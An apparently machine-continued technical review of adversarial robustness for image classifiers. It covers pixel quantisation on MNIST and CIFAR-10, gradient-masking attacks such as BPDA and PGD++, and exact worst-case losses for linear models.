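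A solver can avoid listing every possible rounded image. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) computed the first exact robust accuracies for MNIST classifiers under l-infinity attacks. The method writes the network as linear constraints plus a yes-or-no variable for each unit that could be either on or off within the permitted region. It then searches that region for an input the network misclassifies, or proves that none exists. Each vulnerable pixel of a rounding network would add one more yes-or-no variable.

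Nobody appears to have published such a check for the original rounding network. The nearest result is in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020), which studied networks whose weights and internal signals are binary, or zero where a connection has been removed. These networks also round their inputs, in steps of twice the budget. At a budget of 0.3, the step is 0.6 and the cut-offs are 0.3 and 0.9, so a fully white pixel can drop a level, which it cannot do under rounding at 0.5. Jia and Rinard also trained the networks adversarially. Their larger network scored 96.36% on clean images and 87.90% under PGD, but the solver could confirm robustness on only 77.59%. Because the solver is exact, each remaining image that the network classifies correctly when clean has an adversarial example within the budget.

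PGD thus overstated this network's robustness by ten points, even though its designers had tuned the gradients to make PGD as strong as possible. Earlier versions did worse, with one scoring 87.82% under PGD and 69.04% under the solver. The gap also appears without rounding. Jia and Rinard list 92.05% under PGD and 80.68% verified for a conventional MNIST network from earlier work, with about 1% of images undecided.

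### The same rule inside a PGD-trained network

PGD training arrives at something close to rounding by itself. In the first layer of the robust MNIST network, where only three of the 32 filters do anything, Mądry and colleagues found that each of the three has a single non-zero weight. Such a filter no longer combines neighbouring pixels. It only rescales the image, and together with the bias and the activation function that follow, it computes

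$$\max(0,\ \alpha x - \beta)$$

for constants α and β. The output is zero until x reaches β/α, and then it rises in a straight line. A second robust network, which started from different random weights, had learned the same kind of filter. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) also examined the first layer and concluded that all it does is scale and threshold.

One such filter protects black pixels but not white ones, because its output still changes when an attacker lowers a white pixel from 1 to 0.7. Two filters with different thresholds can protect both. For example,

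$$c(x) = \max(0,\ 2.5x - 0.75) - \max(0,\ 2.5x - 1.75)$$

is 0 for every x up to 0.3 and 1 for every x from 0.7 upwards. No attack within the budget can change c for a fully black or fully white pixel, and c has a useful slope in between. The PGD-trained network passes on three copies of the image with different thresholds, so its second layer has what it needs to do this subtraction. Mądry and colleagues report that the second layer's weights are sparse and large, but not whether they combine in this way.

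This may also explain why the hand-built copy of the network failed completely while plain rounding does not. Rounding fixes both ends of the scale, but a hand-made layer of thresholds does so only if the next layer subtracts the thresholded copies in the right proportions.

### Why training takes so much effort

Tramèr and colleagues ask why a network needs 40 attack steps per update to find two filters and a subtraction, if these are enough to protect most pixels. They leave the question open but add that an answer could help on ImageNet, where no comparably simple rule is known. Other researchers have suggested at least three answers.

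Mądry and colleagues attribute the difficulty to capacity. A boundary that separates whole regions around the images is more complicated than one that separates only the images, so the network has to be larger. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* objects that the robust network leaves 29 of its first-layer filters unused, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to add capacity. The objection is strong for the first layer, but the later layers use their capacity more fully, and very small networks fail under PGD training.

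Another answer is a shortage of data. Eykholt and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Schmidt and colleagues in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number of examples needed to learn a robust one grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of pixels.

The last answer is that training spends much of its time discovering the threshold, and there is some direct evidence for this. When Eykholt and colleagues put a rounding step in front of the network and then trained it adversarially, it reached 90% accuracy under attack 14 times faster than with the method of Mądry and colleagues. They report that with rounding and no adversarial training, the network reached 80% in a thirty-third of the time, but elsewhere in the paper they give its accuracy as 74.64%, so the exact speedup is uncertain. A 33-fold speedup is roughly what we would expect, because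 40-step PGD training needs 41 passes per update and ordinary training needs one.

The 14-fold saving is the most useful practical result here. It suggests that a known regularity in the data is worth building into the classifier even when adversarial training follows. But the comparison leaves out how people found the regularity, which was by looking at MNIST's pixel values and seeing that nearly all were black or white. PGD training did not use this regularity and would run unchanged on data that lacks it.

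### Rotated digits and other small changes

Tramèr and colleagues also weakened both defences by simply rotating each digit by 20 degrees before running iterative FGSM with a budget of 0.3. The rounding network and the PGD-trained network each kept only 65% accuracy, although rotation alone caused less than 5% error. Also flipping five random pixels per image brought both below 50%. Rotation probably hurts rounding in part because redrawing a tilted digit on a square grid creates more grey pixels, and those are the ones an attacker can flip.

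An obvious fix is to add rotated digits to the training set. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tested a strong version of this. They trained an MNIST network against the worse of two attacks on each image, either l-infinity noise or a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a small shift. The network's accuracy was 83.8% when the attacker had to choose one attack, but fell to 62.6% when the attacker could combine a smaller rotation with less noise.

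Thresholds can even make other attacks harder to detect. An attacker with an l2 budget can use it to push a few black pixels past the threshold. But the slope of the filter is zero at a black pixel, so gradient attacks don't find the change. Tramèr and Boneh found that an l-infinity-trained network looked robust to gradient attacks in the l2 norm, but kept only 11.3% accuracy at an l2 budget of 2 once they added attacks that use no gradients. A network trained on l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together also learned thresholds, and kept 52% accuracy under gradient-free attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports similar filters in such networks, but no consistent link between the number of these filters and gradient masking.

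Rounding does little against an attacker who moves brightness from one pixel to its neighbours. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) measured attacks by how much brightness they moved and how far, and found rounding only marginally better than no defence. Rounding can also erase changes that matter. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), images that people read as a new digit became identical to the original after rounding, so the classifier confidently gave them the old label, which was now wrong.

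### What an MNIST result is worth

A high score on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 is weak evidence that a defence will work on photographs, because a rule that depends on black-and-white pixels achieves much of that score. Designers of a new method should compare it with rounding as well as with an undefended network, and inspect the first layer to see whether the method has merely learned to threshold. They should also report results at more than one budget. Eykholt and colleagues found that at 0.35 the PGD-trained network fell to 34.88%, while rounding combined with adversarial training kept 87.13%.

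A poor score is more informative, because a defence that can't beat rounding on MNIST has failed on data that make robustness unusually easy. There is little reason to expect it to do better on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and Boneh argue for keeping MNIST as a benchmark for a similar reason, since no network they trained could resist l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together even on these simple images.

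## Carrying pixel quantisation over to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Rounding protects MNIST digits because few of their pixels are grey. Photographs contain many intermediate values, although the attacker's budget is only about a tenth of the one used for MNIST. With a smaller budget, the attacker can push fewer pixels across a rounding threshold, but each pixel that crosses one still changes by a large part of the range. On colour images these two effects roughly cancel, so quantisation alone gives little protection.

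### What quantisation does to evenly spread pixels

Quantisation replaces each pixel value with the nearest of a few fixed levels. With three levels at 0, 0.5 and 1, the thresholds are at 0.25 and 0.75. With ε = 8/255, an attacker can push a value across a threshold only if the value is within 8/255 of that threshold, so the vulnerable values around each threshold form a band 16/255 wide.

Suppose, for illustration, that the values in a CIFAR-10 image are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The two bands then contain 32/255 of them (about 12.5%), or about 385 of the 3,072 values. Each of these can change by 0.5, sixteen times the budget. The MNIST column below uses the average number of grey pixels from Tramèr and colleagues.

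| | MNIST, two levels, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, three levels, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Values per image | 784 | 3,072 |
| Values the attacker can flip | about 47 | about 385 |
| Size of each flip | 1 | 0.5 |
| Largest total change without quantisation | 235 | 96 |
| Largest total change after quantisation | 47 | 193 |

Rounding cuts the attacker's total change to a fifth on MNIST, but quantisation doubles it on the evenly spread CIFAR-10 image. The doubling overstates the harm, because a value just below a threshold can only jump up, and the attacker would prefer about half of these values to jump down. The total change that helps the attacker is therefore about 96, the same as without quantisation.

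The number of levels makes no difference to this result. Take a linear unit that gives one pixel the weight w. Without quantisation, the attacker gains ε|w| from that pixel. With k evenly spaced levels there are k − 1 thresholds, and the chance that the pixel lies within ε of one, on the side from which the attacker wants to cross, is ε(k − 1). A crossing is worth |w|/(k − 1), so the average gain is

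$$\epsilon\,(k-1)\times\frac{|w|}{k-1} = \epsilon\,|w|$$

as long as ε is less than half the distance between levels. Using more levels makes the jumps smaller but more frequent. Real photographs don't have perfectly even pixel values and real networks aren't linear, so this is only a guide. But it does suggest that quantisation can help only where pixel values keep away from the thresholds.

### Fitting the levels to the data

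An obvious improvement is to put the thresholds where few pixels lie. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) show how fixed levels can fail, using one-pixel images with values near 0.6 in one class and near 1 in the other. Rounding to 0 or 1 turns them all into 1, so no classifier can tell the classes apart. Chen and colleagues therefore derived a codebook of pixel values from each dataset and replaced every pixel of a test image with the nearest entry.

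The entries in a good codebook must be far enough apart that a small change can't move a pixel from one to another, but every pixel must also have an entry close by, so that the image loses little information. MNIST meets both requirements because its pixels form two well-separated clusters, and Chen and colleagues could even certify robustness for some MNIST images. The colours in CIFAR-10 don't form such clusters, so keeping the images recognisable to the network takes many small clusters packed closely together. An attacker can easily push pixels at the edge of one cluster into a neighbouring one.

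To attack these defences, they used BPDA. Their smooth stand-in for the rounding is an average of the levels c₁ to c_k that gives more weight to nearby ones:

$$g(x) = \frac{\sum_{t} c_t\, e^{-\alpha |x-c_t|}}{\sum_{t} e^{-\alpha |x-c_t|}}$$

With levels 0 and 1 and α = 10, a pixel at 0.45 rounds to 0, but g maps it to 0.27 and has a slope of about 4 there. The attack can use this slope to detect that raising the pixel would matter, whereas the rounding function is flat there and gives no useful gradient.

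Rounding pixels to evenly spaced levels substantially improved robustness on MNIST, both for an ordinary network and for a PGD-trained one. It helped less on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same greyscale format, and did not substantially improve robustness on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs or ImageNet. The data-specific codebooks also did poorly against BPDA on complicated images. The perturbations allowed against ordinary networks were small, at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and a single step of 1/255 on ImageNet, so quantisation failed even in a fairly easy test. Chen and colleagues conclude that quantisation is unlikely to make a network with little robustness more robust, except on very simple data.

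### Why black-and-white data need fewer examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, attribute the difference between datasets to the number of training examples a robust classifier needs. They compare two kinds of artificial data, each with two classes and d numbers per image.

In the Gaussian model, an image is a list of d numbers. An image of class y, which is +1 or −1, equals yθ plus random noise. The pattern θ has entries of size about 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). For large images, the noise in any single number can be much stronger than the signal, but the class can still be identified by combining all d numbers. A single labelled example x is enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% error, by using yx as its weights w.

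The same classifier fails under attack, and a rough calculation shows why. A new image gets a score of about w·θ in favour of its correct class, which is about d. An attacker can lower that score by ε‖w‖₁. The weights consist mostly of noise of size σ, so ‖w‖₁ is about σd, and the attack succeeds once εσ is larger than about 1. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the weights to σ/√n. Robustness then requires εσ/√n to stay below about 1, which means

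$$n \gtrsim \epsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough, up to a constant, and that no learning algorithm, however much computation it uses, can succeed with fewer than about ε²√d/log d.

In the Bernoulli model, every number is either −1 or +1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for an accurate classifier, while a linear classifier needs many more to be robust. But a simple non-linear step, replacing each number with its sign, undoes every attack with ε below 1, so a classifier learnt from one example becomes robust. Since these numbers run from −1 to 1, that limit corresponds to 0.5 on the usual 0-to-1 pixel scale. Thresholding can't do the same for the Gaussian model, because the lower bound covers every algorithm, including those that threshold.

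Experiments on real images fit the theory. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed threshold functions, max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε)), after which the network needed far fewer training images to become robust. With thresholds set for ε = 0.1 and no adversarial training, the network came close to the best robust accuracy then known for perturbations of that size. On CIFAR-10, threshold filters made no significant difference.

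They also varied the amount of training data on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of over 600,000 photographs of house numbers. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, a PGD-trained network correctly classified almost all its training images under attack, but only 47% of test images. The network was therefore large enough to fit its training images robustly, but that robustness didn't carry over to new images.

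On this account, thresholding replaces training data with prior knowledge, which has to be true of the dataset. The theory doesn't prove that CIFAR-10 is too small for robust training. Schmidt and colleagues point out that real images may have weaker noise than their model, and that an algorithm could do well on real data while failing on most other patterns θ.

### Changing the pixels of the same pictures

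MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in much more than their pixel values. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) isolated the effect of pixel values by altering them while keeping the pictures recognisable.

The theoretical example uses images of d random pixels with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The label depends on whether the first pixel exceeds 0.5 in one version, and on whether the sum of all the pixels exceeds d/2 in the other. Both versions have a perfect classifier, and an invertible transformation of the images turns one task into the other. An attacker can defeat the perfect classifier on a fraction 2ε of images in the first version, but on at least 1 − 1/(4dε²) in the second. For d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, that is 6% of images in the first and at least 92% in the second. Two tasks that can both be classified perfectly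 can therefore differ greatly in how robust a classifier can be.

For the experiments on CIFAR-10, they pushed every colour value towards 0 or 1 with the function

$$\hat{x} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p} + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The parameter p sets how far each pixel value is pushed towards 0 or 1. At p = 2 the image is unchanged, and at p = ∞ every value becomes 0 or 1. A value of 0.6, for example, becomes 0.72 at p = 4 and 0.91 at p = 16. New networks were trained on each version and attacked using PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

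| Saturation level p | Ordinary training, clean | PGD training, clean | PGD training, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (values pulled towards 0.5) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original images) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| ∞ (only 0 and 1) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

At level 16, an ordinary network classifies the pictures almost as well as the originals, yet PGD training gives 79.4% robust accuracy, compared with 43.2% on the originals. Conversely, blurring MNIST digits, which creates more grey pixels, lowered robust accuracy from 95.1% to 83.1% at the strongest blur, while ordinary networks stayed at about 99% on clean images. Rounding the digits to black and white before training raised robust accuracy to 98.1%.

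The attacker changes the images after saturation, so these figures do not measure how well saturation works as a defence. A real attacker changes the photograph first. If a defender then applied the saturation function at p = 16, a value that the attacker had moved from 0.5 to 0.531 would become 0.854, enlarging the change elevenfold.

The last row shows the same thing for rounding. On images that contain only 0 and 1, rounding undoes every change smaller than 0.5, so if a rounding step came first, the ordinary network's 80.3% clean accuracy would also be its certified accuracy. That is slightly higher than the accuracy from PGD training, and it would require no extra training. But the defender cannot reduce a photograph to 0s and 1s before the attacker changes it. Even without an attack, restricting every colour value to 0 or 1 lowers an ordinary network's accuracy by about 15 points.

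Ding and colleagues tested two explanations for why saturated data are easier to defend, and neither accounted for the effect. The first was that attackers have less room to change values at the ends of the range, since pixels can't go below 0 or above 1. Removing that limit lowered the result on fully saturated CIFAR-10 only from 79.7% to 79.4%. The second was that saturation puts more distance between classes. When they shrank the contrast of black-and-white MNIST until its classes were as close together as those of a blurred version, robust accuracy was 98.5%, compared with 89.6% for the blurred version.

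A dataset that is harder to classify is therefore not necessarily a better test of robustness. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD training gave 81.2% clean and 65.3% robust accuracy. After an edge detector turned the same pictures into outlines, the figures rose to 87.2% and 86.6%, even though an ordinary network classified the outlines less accurately than the original pictures. Rounding may help a lot with line drawings or scanned text, and users can check this in advance by counting the pixels within ε of a threshold.

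### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones that record which thresholds it exceeds. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a value of 0.5 becomes (1, 1, 0, 0) and a value of 0.7 becomes (1, 1, 1, 0). This lets the network treat each part of the brightness range separately. But an attacker can still change an entry from 0 to 1 by moving a value from 0.59 to 0.61, and having many thresholds creates many such opportunities.

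The encoding also has no useful gradient, so weak attacks can overstate its robustness. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, its accuracy was 50% under an earlier attack but 0% when Athalye and colleagues attacked it with BPDA. A version that combined the encoding with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%. In the same study, PGD training without the encoding kept 47%, so adding the encoding reduced robustness. A likely reason is that the encoding also weakens the attack used in training, so the network learns to resist only weak adversarial examples.

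### Soft quantisation and noisy images

Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018) made the most direct attempt to replace PGD training with quantisation in *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?*. They put a smooth version of the rounding step in front of the network and trained the network on images with random noise, without using attacks. They claimed results comparable to PGD training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Zheng withdrew the preprint nine days after posting it, without stating a reason in the withdrawal notice.

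A soft-quantisation layer with K thresholds t₁ to t_K can take the form

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(x-t_k)}}$$

The constant α sets how sharp the steps are, and an infinite α gives ordinary quantisation. Zheng and colleagues chose very sharp steps, using one threshold with α = 1,000 for MNIST, two with α = 25,500 for CIFAR-10 and eight with α = 10,000 for ImageNet. In the formula above with α = 25,500, the slope at a distance of 0.01 from a threshold contains the factor e⁻²⁵⁵, which rounds to zero in single precision.

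They start from the first-order approximation that the worst loss within the budget is about L + ε‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels. Under this approximation, PGD training keeps both the loss and the l1 norm of its gradient small. The quantisation layer makes the gradient almost zero except where a pixel lies close to a threshold. To reduce the gradient near the thresholds, they train on noisy copies of each image. If the network classifies all the copies correctly, the loss differs little between them. This difference is the integral of the gradient along the path from one copy to another, so they conclude that the gradient must be small there too.

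Neither half of the argument bounds the worst case. A small integral is compatible with a large gradient, because the loss can rise along one part of a path and fall along another. Random noise also tests few of the directions an attacker would choose. The more serious problem lies in the quantisation step. The exact change in the loss after a change δ is

$$L(x+\delta)-L(x)=\int_0^1 g(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt$$

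A small change to the input is certain to have a small effect only if the gradient stays small along the whole path, not just at its start. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.24 and the nearest threshold is 0.25. The gradient at 0.24 is practically zero, so the first-order formula predicts that no small change will matter. But moving the pixel to 0.26 raises the output of a two-threshold layer from 0 to 0.5.

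Making the steps sharper doesn't help, because each step still rises by 1/K, only over a shorter distance. The whole layer rises by 1 between 0 and 1, so its average slope is 1, as it would be without quantisation. The layer concentrates the gradient in narrow bands without reducing the total. This helps on MNIST, where few pixels lie near the band, but a CIFAR-10 image may have hundreds of values within reach of a band.

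Zheng and colleagues recognised that their layer masks gradients, so they tested it in two ways. First, they ran PGD on the complete network. Second, in a test they called BPDA, they removed the layer, ran PGD on the rest of the network, and tried the resulting images on the complete network.

| Dataset and budget | PGD on the complete network | Attack that removes the layer | PGD-trained network |
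|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.49% | 87.32% | about 92% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.01% | 34.43% | 46.62% |
| ImageNet, 4/255, first guess correct | 32.6% | 22.6% | not tested |

The first column mostly measures gradient masking. Under the second attack, the method came within about five points of PGD training on MNIST but fell twelve points short on CIFAR-10, where the results are hard to call comparable. On ImageNet, it classified 22.6% of attacked images correctly, compared with 6.0% for the undefended network, while clean accuracy dropped from 78.0% to 73.4%. Zheng and colleagues had no PGD-trained ImageNet network for comparison, and estimated that training one would take over 1,500 days on a single graphics processor.

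Even the lower figures are probably too high. Zheng and colleagues removed their layer from the forward pass as well as the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues took the same shortcut against thermometer encoding, their attack became many times less effective. The test therefore resembles an attack transferred from another network. This weakness may also affect Zheng and colleagues' finding that fewer thresholds give more robustness, because removing a coarser layer changes the network more, so the attack transfers less well.

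A fair retest would use BPDA with the layer in place, then an attack that needs no gradients. Chen and colleagues came close to this by keeping the rounding on the forward pass, and they found no substantial benefit on CIFAR-10. But they didn't train their networks with noise, so we can't tell from their result how much of the 34.43% would remain. Some of it may come from the noise rather than the quantisation.

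The reported time savings are large but unsurprising. On MNIST, Zheng and colleagues trained in about 5 minutes, 24 times faster than PGD training, which took about 2 hours. On CIFAR-10, they needed 9 hours instead of more than 3 days, which is at least eight times faster. Seven-step PGD training takes eight passes per update, so removing the attack and changing nothing else would already make CIFAR-10 training about eight times faster.

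### Networks with quantised weights

Engineers also quantise networks themselves to save memory and computation, for example by restricting the weights or the activations (the signals that pass between layers) to −1 and 1. Unlike pixel quantisation, this doesn't limit the images an attacker can feed to the network, so there is less reason to expect it to improve robustness. Early tests still looked promising. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) reported better robustness to some attacks, and found that choosing the binary weights at random in one layer could sharply reduce the effect of iterative attacks. They also warned that some binary networks mask their gradients, and ran black-box and white-box tests on models that did not artificially mask them.

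Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, traced most of the apparent robustness to overconfidence. Binary weights tend to produce very large class scores. Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct class a score of 40 and the other 0. It then assigns the wrong class a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is too small for a computer to use. Multiplying both scores by 0.1 leaves the network's answer unchanged but raises that probability to 0.018 and restores a usable gradient.

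Their attack, PGD++, chooses the multiplier automatically. It first measures how strongly the scores respond to changes in the pixels, averaged over some test images, and scales the scores so that the average response is 1. If the network still gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.99, the attack scales the scores again to bring it down. The rest is ordinary PGD. With 20 steps at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

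| Network | Quantised parts | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under PGD++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | none | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, proximal mean-field method | weights | 33.02% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, ProxQuant method | weights | 22.49% | 0.01% |
| ResNet-18 | weights and activations | 8.57% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, proximal mean-field method | weights | 54.11% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16 | weights and activations | 78.01% | 0.01% |

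The VGG-16 network in the last row would have beaten every PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of its time if ordinary PGD had been a sufficient test. Adversarial images made for an ordinary network often fooled the binary networks at least as well as direct attacks did, which was an early sign that the test was not sufficient.

Quantised weights can be combined with adversarial training. Gupta and Ajanthan trained three kinds of binary ResNet-18 with seven-step PGD, and these kept 39.35% to 42.14% accuracy under PGD++, at most two points less than under ordinary PGD. The full-precision network kept 47.17% after the same training. Binary weights can therefore make a robust network smaller and faster to run, but in these tests they lowered robust accuracy by at least five points and didn't remove the need for attacks in training.

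## Solving the worst case exactly in linear, kernel and shallow models

Quantisation fails on photographs because nothing ensures that the network behaves well across the whole permitted region. This is much easier to ensure for a linear classifier, because its worst permitted change has a formula that a trainer can put into the loss instead of running an attack. Researchers have extended the idea to kernel machines and to networks with one hidden layer, but those formulas cover a different kind of attacker or a restricted set of networks.

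### The worst case for a linear classifier

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, predicts the sign of w·x + b. Its margin on an image x is m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is correct. Adding a change δ to the image changes the margin by y(w·δ). The pixel-by-pixel argument behind FGSM shows that the largest reduction an l-infinity attacker can cause is exactly ε‖w‖₁.

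For other norms, the largest fall is ε times the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*, which is the largest value of w·z over all z of norm at most 1. The dual of the l-infinity norm is the l1 norm, and the l2 norm is its own dual. Any loss ℓ that decreases as the margin grows is highest where the margin is lowest, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(y(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b)\big)=\ell\big(m-\epsilon\|w\|_*\big)$$

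With the logistic loss and an l-infinity attacker, min-max training on n images becomes

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\Big(1+\exp\big(-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)+\epsilon\|w\|_1\big)\Big)$$

The training objective no longer contains an inner maximisation, so each update takes one gradient pass instead of K + 1. Testing needs no attack either, because an image is safe exactly when its margin exceeds ε‖w‖₁. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that the training objective is convex whenever the loss is convex and decreasing, so a suitable solver can find its global minimum.

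The formula lets pixel values leave the range from 0 to 1, but an attacker can't make a black pixel darker. With this limit, the exact fall in the margin is the sum over all pixels of |wᵢ| times the distance that pixel i can move in the harmful direction, up to ε. This sum is just as quick to compute, and the limit matters on MNIST because most pixels there are fully black or white.

With ten classes, the classifier has a weight vector for each class, and the correct class must outscore every other. The attacker can lower its lead over class j by up to ε‖w_y − w_j‖₁, so checking nine inequalities per example still gives the exact robust accuracy. But the change that most helps one wrong class may not help another, so the worst cross-entropy loss has no similarly simple formula. Lowering every lead by its maximum amount at once gives an upper bound on this loss, which training can minimise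 instead.

The term ε‖w‖₁ looks like an ordinary l1 weight penalty, which engineers add to the loss to keep weights small. The difference is that here it sits inside the loss, so its effect depends on the image. Suppose ‖w‖₁ = 6 and ε = 0.3, which makes the term 1.8:

| Margin | Ordinary logistic loss | Worst-case loss | Ordinary loss plus a penalty of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0003 | 1.80 |
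| 2 | 0.127 | 0.598 | 1.93 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.953 | 2.49 |
| −5 | 5.007 | 6.801 | 6.81 |

This attacker cannot make the classifier mislabel an image with a margin of 10, and the attack hardly changes the loss on that image. The ordinary penalty adds 1.8 for every image, so it keeps shrinking the weights even when all the images are safe. Adding the penalty to the ordinary loss gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1, but the bound is loose for images the classifier already handles well.

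### The best robust rule for two Gaussian classes

A simple model of the data shows which features a robust classifier should use. Suppose the two classes are equally common and feature i of an example equals yμᵢ plus independent noise with variance 1. For a linear rule with weights w and no bias, the margin is normally distributed with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

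$$\text{clean accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\|w\|_2}\right),\qquad \text{robust accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\epsilon\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}\right)$$

Clean accuracy is highest at w = μ. For robust accuracy, assume that all the means are positive, in which case no weight should be negative. The numerator is then the sum of wᵢ(μᵢ − ε), so the attacker has in effect reduced every mean by ε. The best weights are μᵢ − ε where this is positive and 0 elsewhere. With means of either sign, the rule is to move each one towards zero by ε and stop at zero:

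$$w_i=\mathrm{sign}(\mu_i)\,\max(|\mu_i|-\epsilon,\ 0)$$

Dobriban and colleagues prove that no linear classifier does better than this rule, including when one class is more common and the rule needs a bias. They cite earlier work showing that when the classes are equally common, linear classifiers are optimal among all classifiers, so a deep network couldn't improve on this rule either.

Suppose one feature has mean 1 and 25 features have mean 0.2, with ε = 0.3. The standard rule uses all 26. Its weights give w·μ = 2, ‖w‖₂ = 1.41 and ‖w‖₁ = 6, so its clean accuracy is Φ(2/1.41), or 92.1%. The attacker subtracts 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 from the numerator, which leaves 0.2, and accuracy falls to 55.6%. The robust rule keeps only the strong feature and scores Φ(1) = 84.1% on clean data and Φ(0.7) = 75.8% under attack. Other budgets give:

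| ε | Standard rule, clean | Standard rule, attacked | Robust rule, clean | Robust rule, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92.1% | 83.9% | 91.3% | 84.8% |
| 0.2 | 92.1% | 71.4% | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| 0.3 | 92.1% | 55.6% | 84.1% | 75.8% |
| 0.5 | 92.1% | 24.0% | 84.1% | 69.1% |

The trade-off between the two accuracies comes from the weak features. Together they carry as much clean signal as the strong one, since 25 × 0.2² = 1. But an attacker who can move each of them by 0.3 turns a mean of 0.2 into −0.1, so each then points to the wrong class on average. A classifier can use them to reach 92% clean accuracy or ignore them to reach 76% robust accuracy. Giving each a small weight of 0.05, against 1 for the strong feature, yields 88.7% clean and 71.2% robust accuracy. More data or a longer search won't produce 92% and 76% together, because the data distribution itself sets the limit. PGD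 training may lose clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a similar reason, though we can't establish that from a Gaussian model.

This trade-off disappears under an l2 budget. The attacker subtracts ε‖w‖₂, which lowers the ratio inside Φ by ε for every rule. The rule that is best on clean data is therefore also best under attack. At an l2 budget of 0.3, the standard rule in the example has 86.7% accuracy under attack.

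Dobriban and colleagues show that a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy returns if one class is rarer. In one of their examples, a fifth of the inputs belong to the positive class, the mean vector has length 1 and the l2 budget is 0.5. By their formulas, robust accuracy is highest when the rule doubles the threshold for answering "positive". This raises robust accuracy from 79.2% to 81.4% but lowers clean accuracy from 88.8% to 86.3%, and the share of clean positive inputs that the rule recognises drops from 62% to 35%. Always answering "negative" would score 80%, so overall robust accuracy is a poor guide here to how well the rule handles the rare class.

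With three classes in a row, the best robust rule of this linear type sometimes never predicts the middle class. If that class's region is narrower than 2ε, an attacker can push every point out of it, so the region makes no prediction robust and leaves less space for the neighbouring classes. Something similar may explain why the very small MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues predicted a single class after PGD training.

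Learning the robust rule from data can take little computation, with only one pass over the training set. Dobriban and colleagues prove that if the loss is minus the margin and the weights have length at most 1, the optimal weights are found by averaging yᵢxᵢ over the training set, moving every coordinate towards zero by ε, and rescaling. The average must still be accurate, which is why robustness needs so many examples in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues.

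### Other losses and models

*Exact Solutions of the Inner Optimization Problem of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a conference paper, derives worst-case losses for a range of models. An earlier and longer version, *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022), lists them by loss and norm:

| Model | Loss | Attacker's norm | Form of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
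| Linear regression | squared | any | closed form |
| Linear classifier | logistic or hinge | any | closed form |
| Two-layer network | classification | any | difference of convex functions |
| Graphical model | log-likelihood | Euclidean | search over one number |
| Graphical model | log-likelihood | largest entry | semidefinite program |
| Matrix completion | squared | Euclidean or largest entry | closed form |

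The linear rows follow from the dual norm. The worst squared error is (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖\*)², because the attacker can always push the prediction further from y. The worst hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m + ε‖w‖\*). Graphical models describe which variables depend on which, and matrix completion fills in missing entries such as film ratings, so neither helps much with images.

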